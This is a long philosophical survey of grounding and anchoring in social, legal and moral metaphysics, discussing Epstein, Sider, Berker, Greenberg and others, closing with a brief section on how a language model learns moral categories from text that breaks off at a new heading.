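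He suggests a solution based on Kit Fine's theory of essence. Having Socrates as a member is part of what the set containing only Socrates is. For Fine, this is not a modal fact, but it helps explain why the set necessarily contains him. Similarly, the Conventions might ground only the rule, and its necessity might follow from that. They would then explain a necessity, at least indirectly, even though they might never have existed. In simple cases, a contingent fact can explain a necessary one. For example, the fact that someone is alive explains why she is either alive or not. But it is controversial whether her being alive also explains why that fact is *necessary*.

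## What explains why certain facts ground others?

Passinsky's proposal relies on the idea that when one fact grounds another, the fact that it does so can itself have grounds. Metaphysicians disagree about what these further grounds would be. In *Ground grounded*, Sider (2020) gives the example of an enormously complicated physical fact, Q, that grounds the fact that New York is a city. He asks whether the fact that Q grounds this has a ground of its own.

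Sider thinks a grounding fact partly about a city must itself have a ground. According to a principle he calls Purity, no basic, ungrounded fact involves a concept like *city*. In his metaphor, God did not need to mention cities when she decreed how the world would be. The fact that the Bureau's printing grounds Billy's being a dollar is partly about dollars, so on Sider's view it has a ground too.

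This seems to start a regress. Let P be the fact that the Bureau printed Billy and D the fact that Billy is a dollar:

1. P grounds D.
2. X₁ grounds the fact that P grounds D.
3. X₂ grounds the fact that X₁ grounds the fact that P grounds D.

The series continues without end. The metaphysician Karen Bennett once worried about it, but Sider argues that it is harmless. Many philosophers are troubled by a chain in which P has a ground, that ground has its own ground, and so on without end, because then arguably nothing would get the chain started. In this series, each line instead answers a new question. One can similarly ask what grounds the fact that there is at least one number, then the fact that there are at least two, and so on forever, with an answer each time.

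### Three answers

Bennett and Louis deRosset hold that the ground alone explains why it grounds what it does. If P grounds D, then P also grounds the fact that P grounds D. Sider objects that when a fact about quantum mechanics grounds a fact about a city, the first fact contains nothing about grounding or cities. Relations normally hold because of something that connects the things related. For example, facts about Harry alone do not explain why Harry met Sally. Shamik Dasgupta adds that any fact P grounds both "P or Q" and "not not P". On Bennett and deRosset's view, P explains both grounding facts, though one seems to have something to do with "or" and the other with "not".

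This answer seems to give the practices that set up the category of dollars no role in the explanation. Someone who asked why the Bureau's notes are dollars and Hasbro's are not would learn only that the Bureau printed them. The answer is much more plausible if the full ground of Billy's being a dollar consists of P, the fact that the Bureau printed it, together with our acceptance of the Bureau's authority. It is then easier to believe that these two facts also explain why they make Billy a dollar. The view of Bennett and deRosset therefore fits conjunctivism better than it fits Epstein's framework.

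The second answer appeals to essence, or what it is to be a thing of a certain kind. Rosen (2010) explored this approach, and Dasgupta developed it. On Dasgupta's version, P grounds D because P is true and it is essential to being a dollar that if the Bureau printed Billy, then Billy is a dollar. This raises the question of what grounds the fact about essence. Dasgupta replies that such facts are "autonomous", meaning that they are not the kind of fact that could have a ground. He compares them to definitions in an axiomatic system. The lack of a proof for a definition is not a gap in the system, because definitions aren't candidates for proof.

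Sider answers that definitions fall outside the scope of proof only because we have restricted provability to sentences of a certain language. Metaphysical explanation has no such restriction, since we can ask of any fact what makes it hold. His objection seems especially strong for dollars. Why notes from the Bureau are dollars has a long, well-documented historical answer, even if it may be pointless to ask why a set has its members essentially. A defender of essences could reply, as could someone with a generous view of properties, that this history explains only why people care about the category.

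The third answer is that general laws of metaphysics connect grounds with what they ground, much as laws of nature connect causes with effects. Tobias Wilsch has defended an account of this kind. Schaffer (2017) argues in *The Ground Between the Gaps* that there is a gap even between a water molecule and the two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that make it up. As Sider describes Schaffer's view, a metaphysical explanation has three parts: the fact to be explained, its ground, and a bridge principle that links them. Some of these principles have no grounds.

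A frame principle looks like a bridge principle, but there are two ways to write the law for dollars:

- *Narrow:* If the Bureau printed a bill, it is a dollar.
- *General:* If a community accepts a condition for being its money, whatever meets that condition is its money.

The narrow law can hardly be a basic law of metaphysics, because it mentions a government office in Washington. Something must have set it up, and the obvious candidate is people's practices, as in Epstein's picture. The general law could more plausibly be basic, because it doesn't mention any particular institution. But it makes Billy's being a dollar depend on both the printing and the acceptance, so acceptance is one of the grounds, as conjunctivists say.

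We face a similar choice in physics. We can say that dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and explain this rule by the Earth's mass. Or we can use the general law of gravitation, and treat the Earth's mass as one of the facts we apply it to. The choice makes no substantive difference. But the comparison fails on the point Epstein cares about most, because the 9.8 rule is false on the Moon, whereas he thinks our rule for war criminals holds even in worlds without our treaties.

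Sider rejects all three answers because he thinks the true one is probably too complicated to state. We cannot say exactly which physical facts make New York a city, and he sees no reason why facts about grounding should be simpler. He lists kinds of facts that might contribute, including general patterns in what happens, facts about what is possible, and facts about language. On this view, practices such as the way millions of people treat the Bureau's notes could be part of what grounds the fact that the printing makes Billy a dollar, even if there is no simple formula for how.

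### Is the principle a premise or a rule?

If a frame principle helps to explain why Billy is a dollar, it could be another ground, alongside the printing, or a rule that licenses the step from the printing to Billy's being a dollar.

The choice resembles a puzzle about logic from an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows from the others. The tortoise accepts that too, but then asks for another premise stating that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set, and so on without end. The usual moral is that we need rules of inference, which added premises cannot replace.

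Sider finds the same mistake in the claim that P can fully ground D only together with the fact that P grounds D. If every collection of grounds needed such an addition, the enlarged collection would need one too, and no fact would ever have a full ground. The mathematician Bernard Bolzano noticed in 1837 that a principle of this sort generates an endless list of further grounds.

So we have good reason not to count the fact that P grounds D among the grounds of D. But some principles may still be among them. Suppose the grounds of D are P and the general fact that all bills printed by the Bureau are dollars. The general fact works like the first premise in "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is mortal". We still need a rule to get to the conclusion, but an ordinary rule of logic is enough. Carroll's puzzle shows that some rules can't be premises, but it doesn't settle whether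 the rule about dollars is one of them.

### Epstein's regress argument

In chapter 9 of *The Ant Trap*, Epstein argues that the anchors cannot be among the grounds. As Hawley sets out the argument, it begins by supposing that they are:

1. Billy's being a dollar has two partial grounds: the printing, and our collective acceptance of the frame principle.
2. The frame principle states that if the Bureau printed a bill, that fact grounds the bill's being a dollar.
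3. By the first step, the printing is not enough to ground this, because our acceptance is needed too.
4. So what we collectively accept is false.

We could try to make it true by accepting a longer principle, which includes our acceptance of the first principle among the conditions for being a dollar. But our acceptance of the longer principle would then also be a ground, and the longer principle doesn't mention it. We would need a third principle, then a fourth, and so on. Hawley agrees that this would be hopeless, and adds that nobody has such complicated attitudes.

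The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that are themselves the fault in a theory from those that reveal some other fault. Epstein's regress is the second kind. It reveals that people would be accepting something false, and that making the principle longer cannot fix this.

Hawley's objection relies on her point that people can accept a rule without thinking about grounding. If they accept only that bills printed by the Bureau are dollars, their acceptance makes this true. The conditional they accept and the fact that the Bureau printed Billy then ground the fact that Billy is a dollar, and no regress begins. One might reply that Searle's phrase "counts as" already expresses grounding, so that anyone who accepts his rule accepts a claim about grounding. Hawley is unsure whether it does. She suggests looking for a case in which As count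 as Bs and Bs also count as As, which would be impossible if the phrase expressed grounding, but she hasn't found a clean example. Epstein mentions her objection in his reply but does not answer it separately.

Sider's discussion of general facts raises a difficulty for Hawley's solution. Many philosophers think that a general fact is partly grounded in its instances. "If the Bureau printed Billy, Billy is a dollar" is an instance of the general conditional about dollars. On the simplest reading, this instance is true either because the Bureau did not print Billy or because Billy is a dollar. Since the Bureau did print Billy, Billy's being a dollar makes the instance true. So Billy's being a dollar would help ground the general conditional, which would help ground Billy's being a dollar. Hawley can avoid the circle by leaving the conditional out and saying that the grounds are the printing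 and our *acceptance* of the conditional. Or she can say that we accept something stronger than a plain "if … then", such as a rule.

A conjunctivist could also keep the reference to grounding but weaken it to partial grounding. Suppose people accept that if the Bureau printed a bill, that fact *partially* grounds its being a dollar. This is true on the conjunctivist's view, since the printing is one of two partial grounds. It also implies that any bill the Bureau printed is a dollar, because partial grounding, like full grounding, is factive. So the argument works only against someone who thinks people accept a claim about *full* grounding, and hardly anyone outside philosophy has a view about that.

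The argument also seems to apply only when the anchors are attitudes towards a principle. Generations of printers helped anchor the category *italic* by copying slanted letters, but copying is not an attitude towards a principle that might turn out to be false.

### Grounding the principle

Hawley is inclined to think that the frame principle is a ground of Billy's being a dollar. She also mentions an alternative, on which the principle is not a ground of that fact but is still itself grounded by our acceptance. Epstein's regress argument, even if sound, does not rule out this alternative. On this view the frame principle is a rule, and we can then ask what grounds the fact that the rule holds, much as Sider asks what grounds the fact that Q makes New York a city.

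Epstein replies that anchoring and grounding connect different things, because anchors determine a way of grounding facts, which is not itself a fact. If he is right, our acceptance cannot ground the frame principle, because the principle is not the kind of thing that can have grounds.

However, for every way in which facts are grounded, there seems to be a fact that they are grounded in that way. Frame principles are true, and our acceptance can ground the fact that one of them is true. In his reply to Schaffer, Epstein himself formulates the judge's third question by asking what "makes it the case" that a social category has the grounding conditions it does, and whatever is the case is a fact. He could insist that setting up a rule comes first and that the fact that the rule holds is merely a consequence, but then he would need to say what setting up a rule involves beyond making it hold.

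He presents the difference in what the relations connect as "a further good reason" to separate them, in addition to the argument from other worlds. This reason probably could not persuade anyone on its own. If there were war criminals only in worlds with treaties, we could say that the treaties ground the fact that the frame principle holds, and nothing about ways and facts would rule this out. Saying so is awkward only because the principle is supposed to hold in worlds without the treaties, a difficulty that Passinsky's account also faced. This difficulty is the argument from other worlds, applied to the principle instead of the criminal.

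The argument is also less secure when applied to the frame principle. Epstein's premise about grounds covers only *non-modal* facts, but a frame principle is modal, since it begins with "necessarily". To show that the treaties do not ground the principle, he would need the stronger claim he chose to avoid.

### Are legal rules grounds of legal facts?

Philosophers of law discuss many of the same questions, mostly without using the term "anchoring". They also distinguish two kinds of legal fact. One is about what the law is, such as the fact that driving at 80 miles per hour on a certain street is illegal. The other is about a particular act or person, such as the fact that last night's drive was illegal.

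deRosset, in *Legal Grounds*, considers one such drive, adapting a case of Rosen's. Part of what makes it illegal is that the driver was going at 80. It is equally plausible that another part is the law that applies in the town. deRosset generalises this to being married, being a perjurer, holding a cab licence and many other legal statuses. As a first approximation, something has a legal status in virtue of two facts: that it has a certain feature, and that under the applicable law anything with this feature has the status. This makes the legal rule a ground, in the role of a premise.

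The example is convincing, because the same drive would be legal on a road without a speed limit. Epstein can agree, since he allows that the conditions for some categories require a rule to be in force. But it doesn't follow that "war criminal" is one of those categories. So the answer may differ from one legal status to another, and deRosset's pattern fits best where the status consists in breaking or satisfying the local rules.

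Philosophers of law disagree about what makes a rule a legal rule. Legal positivism, as Rosen states it, is the view that law is grounded entirely in social facts, and ultimately in what officials do and the practices their actions belong to. Antipositivists typically hold that moral facts independent of any institution often help ground the law too. Stated this way, both views treat the relation between an enactment and the rule it creates as grounding. Epstein would call that relation anchoring, so legal philosophers have in effect been working with Hawley's alternative.

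A constitution that forbids cruel punishments poses a problem for the simple statement of positivism. Whether flogging is unlawful under it may depend on whether flogging is cruel, which is at least partly a moral question. Many positivists accept this, because cruelty matters to the law only because of the people who adopted the constitution. But then the fact that flogging is unlawful is not grounded wholly in social facts. Samuele Chilovi's thesis *Grounding Legal Reality* criticises Rosen's formulation and a later one by David Plunkett and Scott Shapiro, and proposes one that relies on "social enablers". An enabler, in general, is a fact that allows other facts to be grounds without being a ground itself.

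In the example, the adoption of the constitution would be the enabler that lets the cruelty of flogging make it unlawful. This is close to what Epstein means by an anchor, and the problem that motivates it doesn't involve other possible worlds. That gives some independent support to the idea that setting up conditions is a distinct role. It doesn't show that the role requires a distinct relation, because the adoption of the constitution might just ground the fact that cruelty makes a punishment unlawful.

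Some positivists don't think that social facts are enough even at the end of the chain. Brian Leiter complains in *More on recent “grounding” formulations of legal positivism that exclude Hans Kelsen* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, that the usual formulations leave out Kelsen, one of the most important positivists. Kelsen held that no collection of facts about what people do can by itself imply that anyone *ought* to do anything. Each legal norm gets its validity from a higher one, and at the top is a basic norm that nobody enacted but jurists presuppose. This basic norm resembles one of Schaffer's ungrounded bridge principles, except that Kelsen thought we must assume it to regard a system as law at all.

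### How facts make law

In "How Facts Make Law" (2004), Mark Greenberg asks why practices such as statutes and judicial decisions affect the law in one way and not another. Suppose legislators pass a rule that "dealers must register" while thinking only of arms dealers. On one model, the text determines what the law requires, so antique dealers must register too. On another, what the legislators had in mind determines it, so only arms dealers must. The text and the legislators' thoughts are both facts about what happened, and neither settles which model is correct. If courts have always followed the text, that is another fact about practice, and we can ask why it should matter.

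The later paper *Reasons without values?* argues that practices cannot influence the law in a "brute" way. They must be reasons why the law is as it is, so that someone who knew the practices could in principle understand why the law has this content and not another. Descriptive facts alone leave the choice of model arbitrary. Greenberg concludes that something else must determine how practices count, and that the best candidates are normative facts. For example, if democracy favours holding legislators to the words they voted for, that would be a reason to follow the text.

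In Epstein's terms, the statute anchors the conditions for having to register, and Greenberg asks why it anchors those conditions and not others. Epstein's anchoring schemas describe which kinds of facts set up which kinds of categories, but a description of how statutes work in the United States doesn't explain why they anchor the conditions they do and not others.

The dollar suggests one reason for doubt. People's acceptance of the Bureau's notes is also compatible with more than one set of conditions for being a dollar. Those conditions could cover only the notes the Bureau printed, or perfect copies as well. Hardly anyone thinks a moral fact is needed to choose between these. If practices can settle the conditions for being a dollar without morality, Greenberg needs a reason why they can't do the same for law. His reason is that legal content has to be intelligible in light of what determines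 it. He allows that truths about the concept of law could in principle make it intelligible, but thinks moral facts are better suited to doing so.

In *A Positivist Route for Explaining How Facts Make Law* (2012), Plunkett accepts the demand for intelligibility, gives his own account of what it requires, and argues that a positivist theory can meet it. If he is right, the explanation of how statutes make law need not include any moral facts. On Greenberg's view, by contrast, the facts that explain why a legal category has its conditions include some that no legislature or court could have set up.

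## Do moral facts have anchors as well as grounds?

On Greenberg's view, moral facts help to explain why a statute changes the law in one way rather than another. But moral facts need explaining too. Suppose a householder beats a servant for dropping a cup. The beating hurts and frightens her, the fault was trivial, and she cannot leave without losing her wages. Most people would say that facts like these make the beating wrong. The early twentieth-century moral philosopher W. D. Ross called moral properties "resultant", meaning that a thing can have them only in virtue of having other properties.

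The householder could dispute the grounds. He could say that he never touched her, or that she threw the cup at his child. He could also admit everything and say that a master may correct a servant as he pleases. That defence concerns what the conditions for wrongness are, and it leads to the last of the three questions that Epstein's judge had to ask about Mladić: what makes those the conditions? Epstein extends anchoring beyond social kinds, to gold and electrons, but he does not discuss wrongness. Philosophers have given several answers that would fit his question:

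- A basic moral principle connects pain inflicted for a trivial fault with wrongness, and nothing makes the principle hold.
- The connection is part of the essence of wrongness.
- Human practices or attitudes set it up, as constructivists and relativists think.
- Nothing does, because the grounds already explain all there is to explain.

In *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, Pekka Väyrynen distinguishes particular moral facts, such as that I acted wrongly when I lied to you about where I was last night, from general ones, such as that lying is wrong. The two may have different kinds of explanation. Some philosophers explain general moral facts by the nature of agency or by God's will, and others think the most fundamental ones have no explanation.

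### Do principles help to make acts wrong?

Many moral philosophers assume that the full explanation of why the beating was wrong includes a moral principle as well as facts about the beating. According to *Moral Generalizations and Moral Explanatory Pluralism*, normative ethicists generally agree that principles matter for explanation. The assumption especially suits *non-naturalists*, who hold that some moral facts do not rest on natural facts. They can say that basic principles are the moral facts on which the others rest.

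Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, rejects this assumption. He agrees that principles are *about* what explains what, but denies that they do any explaining of particular moral facts. His argument is a dilemma about how to state a principle, and one of his examples is Ross's principle about promises. ("Prima facie wrong" means, roughly, wrong unless something more important outweighs it.)

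- *Plain version:* Necessarily, if an action breaks a promise, then it is prima facie wrong.
- *Explanatory version:* Necessarily, breaking a promise *makes* an action prima facie wrong.

If the explanatory version is true, breaking a promise is enough by itself to make an action prima facie wrong. We could still list the principle among the grounds, but it would be redundant. The plain version avoids this problem because it doesn't mention grounds. But it gives only a necessary connection, which doesn't generally explain anything. For example, necessarily, whatever is red and round is red, but nobody would explain why a ball is red by citing this together with the fact that it is red and round.

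The argument about redundancy resembles Epstein's regress argument against conjunctivism. In both, a principle states that certain facts are enough, which conflicts with the claim that something else is also needed. One could try to remove the conflict by making the principle cite itself, so that it says that breaking a promise, *together with this very principle*, makes an action prima facie wrong. Berker compares this with the sentence "This sentence is true", which can consistently be either true or not true, with nothing independent to settle which. He thinks that a fact F whose whole content is that F grounds G has the same defect, and that the self-citing principle inherits it.

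In *How Principles Ground*, David Enoch defends principles by distinguishing normative from metaphysical grounding. On a view of this kind, the servant's pain and the triviality of the fault fully ground the wrongness of the beating *normatively*, but they fully ground it *metaphysically* only together with the principle, so the principle is not redundant.

Berker thinks this way out fails. If the two kinds of grounding are unrelated, it is a mystery why a principle about one should help to produce an instance of the other. One could connect them by saying that normative grounding is just metaphysical grounding with the principle left unmentioned. But then a principle about normative grounding is implicitly about what that principle itself helps to ground, so the circularity returns. Berker (2018) separately argues that grounding in ethics is the same relation as grounding in metaphysics.

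Enoch and Epstein both use two relations where most philosophers use one. But Enoch counts a moral principle among the metaphysical grounds of the wrongness of a particular beating, while Epstein holds that a frame principle is not in any sense a ground of the particular social fact.

### Matti and Folke

On Berker's own view, explanation begins with particular cases. Each beating was wrong because of what it did to the servant who was beaten, and a principle may be no more than a summary of such facts. He compares this with the Humean view of laws of nature, on which laws summarise what happens, whereas his principles summarise what *explains* what. He leaves open what grounds the principles themselves, though he mentions the particular cases as one candidate.

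Fogal and Risberg, in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, object that a summary cannot account for the *supervenience* of the moral on the natural, the principle that things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect. They state it like this, where M is the family of moral properties and N the family of natural ones:

(∀F in M)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in N)(Gx & □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

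In words, if anything has a moral property F, it has some natural property G such that, necessarily, everything with G also has F. (G may be enormously complex.)

Their example is a good person called Matti. On Berker's view, Matti's natural properties fully ground his being good. If full grounds necessitate what they ground, then Matti is good in every possible world where he has those properties. But this doesn't imply anything about Folke, who has exactly the same natural properties. Yet it seems impossible for Matti to be good and Folke not to be. Berker can answer that the principle about goodness covers everyone in every world, so it implies that Folke is good too. It does imply this, but a principle that merely summarises the cases doesn't explain why they had to be alike.

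Fogal and Risberg therefore think a moral explanation has three parts: a natural fact, a general principle and the particular moral fact that these two explain. They compare moral principles with causal laws, which plausibly help explain effects without being causes. If the basic principles hold in every possible world, supervenience follows easily, because a thing's moral properties then depend only on its natural properties and on principles that never vary.

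Gideon Rosen doubts that moral principles hold in every metaphysically possible world. He thinks they have a special *normative* necessity, so that a beating just like a wrong one in every nonmoral respect could fail to be wrong in some metaphysically possible world, though not in any normatively possible one. Fogal and Risberg reply that Rosen still accepts a form of supervenience, with normative rather than metaphysical necessity, and has to explain why it holds.

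The principle in Fogal and Risberg's account corresponds to a frame principle, not an anchor. An anchor would be whatever makes the principle hold, and they leave open whether anything does. A philosopher who thinks the basic principles hold without anything making them hold is therefore committed to moral facts that have grounds but no anchors.

### Can the explanation stop there?

Ending the explanation at a principle, or at the grounds themselves, is more plausible for wrongness than for dollars. If someone asks why printing by the Bureau makes a piece of paper a dollar, "it just does" is a bad answer, but it is not obviously a bad answer to why the fact that an act would cause agony counts against doing it. Berker thinks it would be mystery-mongering to treat an act's wrongness as a brute fact, but he allows that perhaps nothing explains why the way agony feels is a reason for a person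 to avoid it in future. This seems to be the best case for thinking some basic moral facts have no anchors.

Explanation might also stop at essences. Sider objected that we can ask what makes any fact hold, and for dollars there is a long historical answer. There is also a history of how people came to condemn cruelty, but realists and constructivists disagree about whether it explains why cruelty *is* wrong. Using that history against the appeal to essence would therefore beg the question.

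Berker has a different objection to explaining grounding by essence. It is part of the nature of conjunction that if *p and q* is true, then *p* is true. But *p and q* does not ground *p*, since *p and q* depends on *p*. So a connection can be part of a thing's nature without being a grounding connection. One could reply by adding "grounds" to the statement of the essence, and saying that it is part of the nature of wrongness that cruelty *grounds* it. Berker answers that this is a general statement, and general statements do not usually make their instances true.

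Van Doorn's *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths* describes a debate about whether non-naturalists must say, implausibly, that some acts are wrong because of a special piece of ontology. The beating seems to be wrong because of what it did to the servant, not because of an extra entity she has never heard of. If we keep the principle out of the grounds, we can say that the pain and the other grounds made the beating wrong, and that the principle or essence is part of the answer to a different question. Constructivists can reply in the same way to the objection that, on their view, cruelty is wrong only because people dislike it.

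### Three things a practice can do

Practices and attitudes bear on morality in at least three ways, only one of which is anchoring. Most simply, they can serve as *grounds*. Suppose the householder had promised the servant Sunday afternoon off and then kept her in to polish the silver. He wronged her partly because he had made a promise, which he could not have done without a practice of promising. Even the strictest moral realist can accept this, because the practice helps to meet a condition for wrongness, and that leaves open where the condition came from.

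A practice or attitude would *anchor* wrongness if it set the conditions for an act to be wrong, for example by making it the case that breaking a promise or hurting someone for a trivial reason makes an act wrong. Constructivists hold that moral facts depend on the attitudes or reasoning of agents, and relativists that they depend on the attitudes of a particular society or person. Berker suggests that constructivism is best understood as a claim about grounding, such as that moral facts hold in virtue of facts about our attitudes. On this reading, our disapproval is among the things that make a beating wrong. Epstein's framework also allows a constructivist to say that only facts about the beating make it wrong, and that our attitudes make those facts count.

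A practice can also settle what a moral *word* refers to. In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Richard Boyd proposes that a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates its use, which is roughly the property that tends, over time, to bring what people say with the word into line with the facts about that property. The word "water" presumably came to refer to H₂O in a similar way, long before anyone knew chemistry. On this theory, our practices explain why "wrong" refers to the property it does, but not why the beating has that property.

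Boyd therefore counts himself a realist. He writes that even if different communities' words picked out different properties, the subject matter in each case would be independent of theory and belief. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes the point that only "what we happen to pick out with words" depends on minds, as it always does.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested Boyd's theory in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose our moral words track a property to do with the consequences of actions. On another planet, much like ours, people use the same words to praise, blame and decide what to do, but their words track a property to do with duties. If beating one innocent servant would frighten the others out of a habit likely to burn the house down, we might say of the beating "That's not wrong", and they might say "That's wrong". On Boyd's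 theory, both remarks could be true, because they are about different properties.

But the two groups surely seem to disagree. In Hilary Putnam's original Twin Earth story, the liquid that people there call "water" is not H₂O, so it is natural to conclude that they and we are talking about different liquids. It is much less natural to conclude that we and the people of Moral Twin Earth are talking about different things, because we would be giving the householder opposite advice.

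In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson points out that the two properties need not be equally natural, meaning equally good at marking real divisions in the world. Each only has to be natural enough for the local attitudes to pick it out. The *Comments* quote him as saying that the two groups may still disagree about whose distinction is more natural. But they were disagreeing about whether to beat the servant, which seems to be a different question.

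As with "war criminal", how far anchoring differs from fixing a word's reference depends on whether practices set up a category or only pick out a property that was already there. Either way, communities whose practices differ enough will end up with different categories, which matters for the hardest test of the idea that attitudes anchor wrongness.

### Slavery in a world that approves of it

A familiar objection to relativism is that it makes slavery acceptable wherever people accept it. If anchoring has the feature Epstein calls universality, so that a category can apply in worlds without its anchors, a philosopher who ties wrongness to attitudes can answer the objection as follows:

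1. Our actual attitudes anchor the principle that enslaving a person makes an act wrong.
2. A principle anchored in this way applies in every possible world, whatever the people there think.
3. There is a possible world where everyone approves of slavery, and where some people enslave others.
4. So those acts of enslavement are wrong.

The reasoning is the same as in the example of Genghis Khan in a world without treaties. It works only if attitudes are anchors. If the attitudes of a society were among the *grounds* of wrongness there, the enslavers' approval would remove a ground, and their acts would not be wrong. A realist, who gives attitudes neither role, agrees with the conclusion for other reasons. The difference between the realist and the anchor theorist shows only when we imagine that our own attitudes had been different:

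| View | Is slavery wrong in a world that approves of it? | What if we ourselves had always approved of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local attitudes are among the grounds of wrongness | No | It would not have been wrong here |
| Our actual attitudes anchor wrongness | Yes | It would still have been wrong, but we would have had a different category and perhaps called it "wrong" |
| Attitudes neither ground nor anchor wrongness | Yes | It would still have been wrong, and we would have been mistaken |

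Epstein's example of the "shlamp" shows what is missing from the middle row. People with other practices might have had the category of shlamps instead of lamps. In the same way, the people in the approving world have their own category, which we can call "wrong\*", and slavery does not belong to it. They are correct when they say that slavery is not wrong\*. We can truly say that they act wrongly, and they can truly say that some of our actions, perhaps helping slaves to escape, are wrong\*, without either side having overlooked anything.

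Realists want more than this. They think that the enslavers are making a mistake about how to treat people, not merely fitting a description that someone else invented. Epstein's own example of food taboos shows that a category can apply everywhere without having any authority over the people it applies to. If we add people to his world of dogs and they eat the dogs, they eat what is taboo in the United States, but hardly anyone would conclude that they are making a mistake.

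An anchor theorist might answer that nobody can condemn slavery from outside every set of attitudes, and that the realist's principles would not persuade an enslaver either. The second point is true, but the realist claimed that the enslavers are mistaken, not that someone could persuade them.

It is also unclear *which* actual attitudes do the anchoring. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries. If the anchors include every attitude people have ever had toward it, slavery may not count as wrong. If they include only present attitudes, then someone who condemned slavery when nearly everyone accepted it may have been using a different category from ours, and may have been wrong by its standards, even though that person seems to have been right.

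The best reply is probably that people can fail to know the conditions of their own categories. A society's disapproval of cruelty, theft and breaking up families might anchor a category that already includes slavery, even if most people don't notice. The early critic of slavery would then be the one applying the category correctly. This resembles Epstein's claim that a court may have to investigate customs to find out what a war crime is. But the reply works only where the right attitudes were present, and we can always imagine a society without them.

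### Tying value to our actual responses

Philosophers had tried this approach to value decades before Epstein wrote about anchoring. The crucial word was "actual". Suppose someone defines wrongness as what people disapprove of. It seems to follow that if everyone came to approve of slavery, slavery would stop being wrong. To prevent this, one can say:

An act in any possible world is wrong if and only if people in the *actual* world disapprove of acts of that kind.

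The usual comparison is with colour. If human eyes changed so that ripe tomatoes looked grey, we could say that tomatoes were still red, because they would still be the sort of thing that looks red to people with the eyes we actually have.

Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone supplied the logic for such definitions in "Two Notions of Necessity" (1980). On the definition above, "Slavery is wrong" is necessary in the ordinary sense. It is true in every world, because we always evaluate it by the same actual attitudes. But we can also ask, of each world, whether the sentence would have been true if *that* world had been the actual one. If the world of the enslavers had been actual, "actual" would have picked out their attitudes and the sentence would have been false, so it is not necessary in this second sense. These two ways of varying the world correspond closely to Epstein's context of obtaining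 and context of anchoring.

David Wiggins made a related suggestion in "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987). He linked a thing's goodness to the approval it calls for, given how we actually tend to respond. He did not mean to reduce goodness to psychology, since he thought we cannot explain the relevant kind of approval without mentioning goodness.

In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis proposed that values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, by which he meant the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. He saw that on such a theory, different things, such as seasickness or petty sleaze, might have been values if our dispositions had been different. Defining values by our actual dispositions would block that conclusion, but Lewis thought this made the worry harder to express without removing it, because we could still have been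 people who said "seasickness is a value" and spoke truly.

Lewis's worry also applies to anchoring, as in the case of the enslavers. But anchoring improves on the definition with "actual" in one respect. That definition makes a fact about us part of what it is for an act in another world to be wrong, much as Schaffer's relations reply makes our rule part of what it is to be a war criminal there. It implies that if the householder lived in another world, the beating would be wrong partly because *we* disapprove of beatings. On Epstein's model, the servant's pain and the triviality of her fault can fully ground the wrongness in that world too, and our attitudes explain only why the category has those conditions. That sounds much closer to what people mean when they call the beating wrong.

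### Wrong, or just not done?

At some formal dinners, custom requires guests to pass the port to the left. Even children can tell this sort of rule from the rule against hurting people, but philosophers have found the difference hard to define. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), Nicholas Southwood rejects two standard accounts of it. One is that moral judgements have a special form, such as being universal or unconditional. The other is that they have a special content, such as respect for persons.

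In a 2012 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, W. A. Edmundson explains Southwood's objection to the content-based account. For Southwood, whether a judgement is moral depends on the justification that the person judging has in mind. Suppose a neighbour thinks the householder shouldn't have beaten the servant, but only because a local by-law forbids it. Her judgement is about how to treat a person, but it is not a moral judgement by Southwood's standard.

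Southwood proposes that moral and conventional judgements differ in their grounds. The grounds of a conventional judgement necessarily include a social practice, while those of a moral judgement include one only derivatively, if at all. A practice is a derivative ground if it serves only to "activate the conditions" of a moral principle, as the householder's promise did. So the judgement that everyone has a duty to obey the law can be moral even though law is a social practice. An ordinary judgement about what the law requires is conventional, because anyone who makes it relies on there being a certain practice around here.

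Edmundson offers a counterexample. An Oxford don who is asked why it is wrong to pass the port to the right might appeal only to some general value that the custom embodies, not to the custom itself, yet his judgement would still seem conventional. Southwood replies that this justification leaves out the fact that the practices are *ours* and that we are attached to them.

By "grounds", Southwood means the justification a person has in mind or would offer if pressed. Epstein's grounds are whatever makes a fact hold, whether or not anyone has it in mind. In the case of passing the port, the two are probably the same. At a table without the custom, passing to the right would break no rule, so the custom is a ground in Epstein's sense, like the speed limit on a road.

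Grounds and anchors are distinct in the case of kosher food. Someone who says that a sandwich isn't kosher will first explain that it contains ham, which is a ground in Epstein's sense. If pressed about why ham matters, she will cite Jewish law, which is an anchor or close to one. So pressing people for reasons can take them from the grounds of a fact to its anchors without their noticing.

The reasons people give for calling an act wrong are good evidence of what they take its grounds to be, but much weaker evidence of its anchors. Someone asked why the beating was wrong will say that it hurt the servant, that the fault was trivial, and then perhaps that one simply mustn't treat people like that. She usually won't cite a practice. A practice could still anchor wrongness, because people can apply a category without knowing what set it up, as the soldier with the handbook of war crimes did.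 Southwood himself does not rule out that all moral judgements are at bottom conventional ones, which we mistakenly project onto the world beyond our practices.

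## What could a language model have learned when it learns moral categories from text?

People can apply the word "wrong" without knowing what set up the category, if anything did. A large language model learns to use the word mostly from what people have written. Developers train it on incomplete stretches of text. For each stretch, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. Developers usually train the model further on selected examples and on people's ratings of its answers.

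A trained model can sort described actions into wrong and not wrong. Its *learned category* is whatever it uses to do this. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and a model's verdict on a case is best defined as the answer it gives most often.

### What moral text contains

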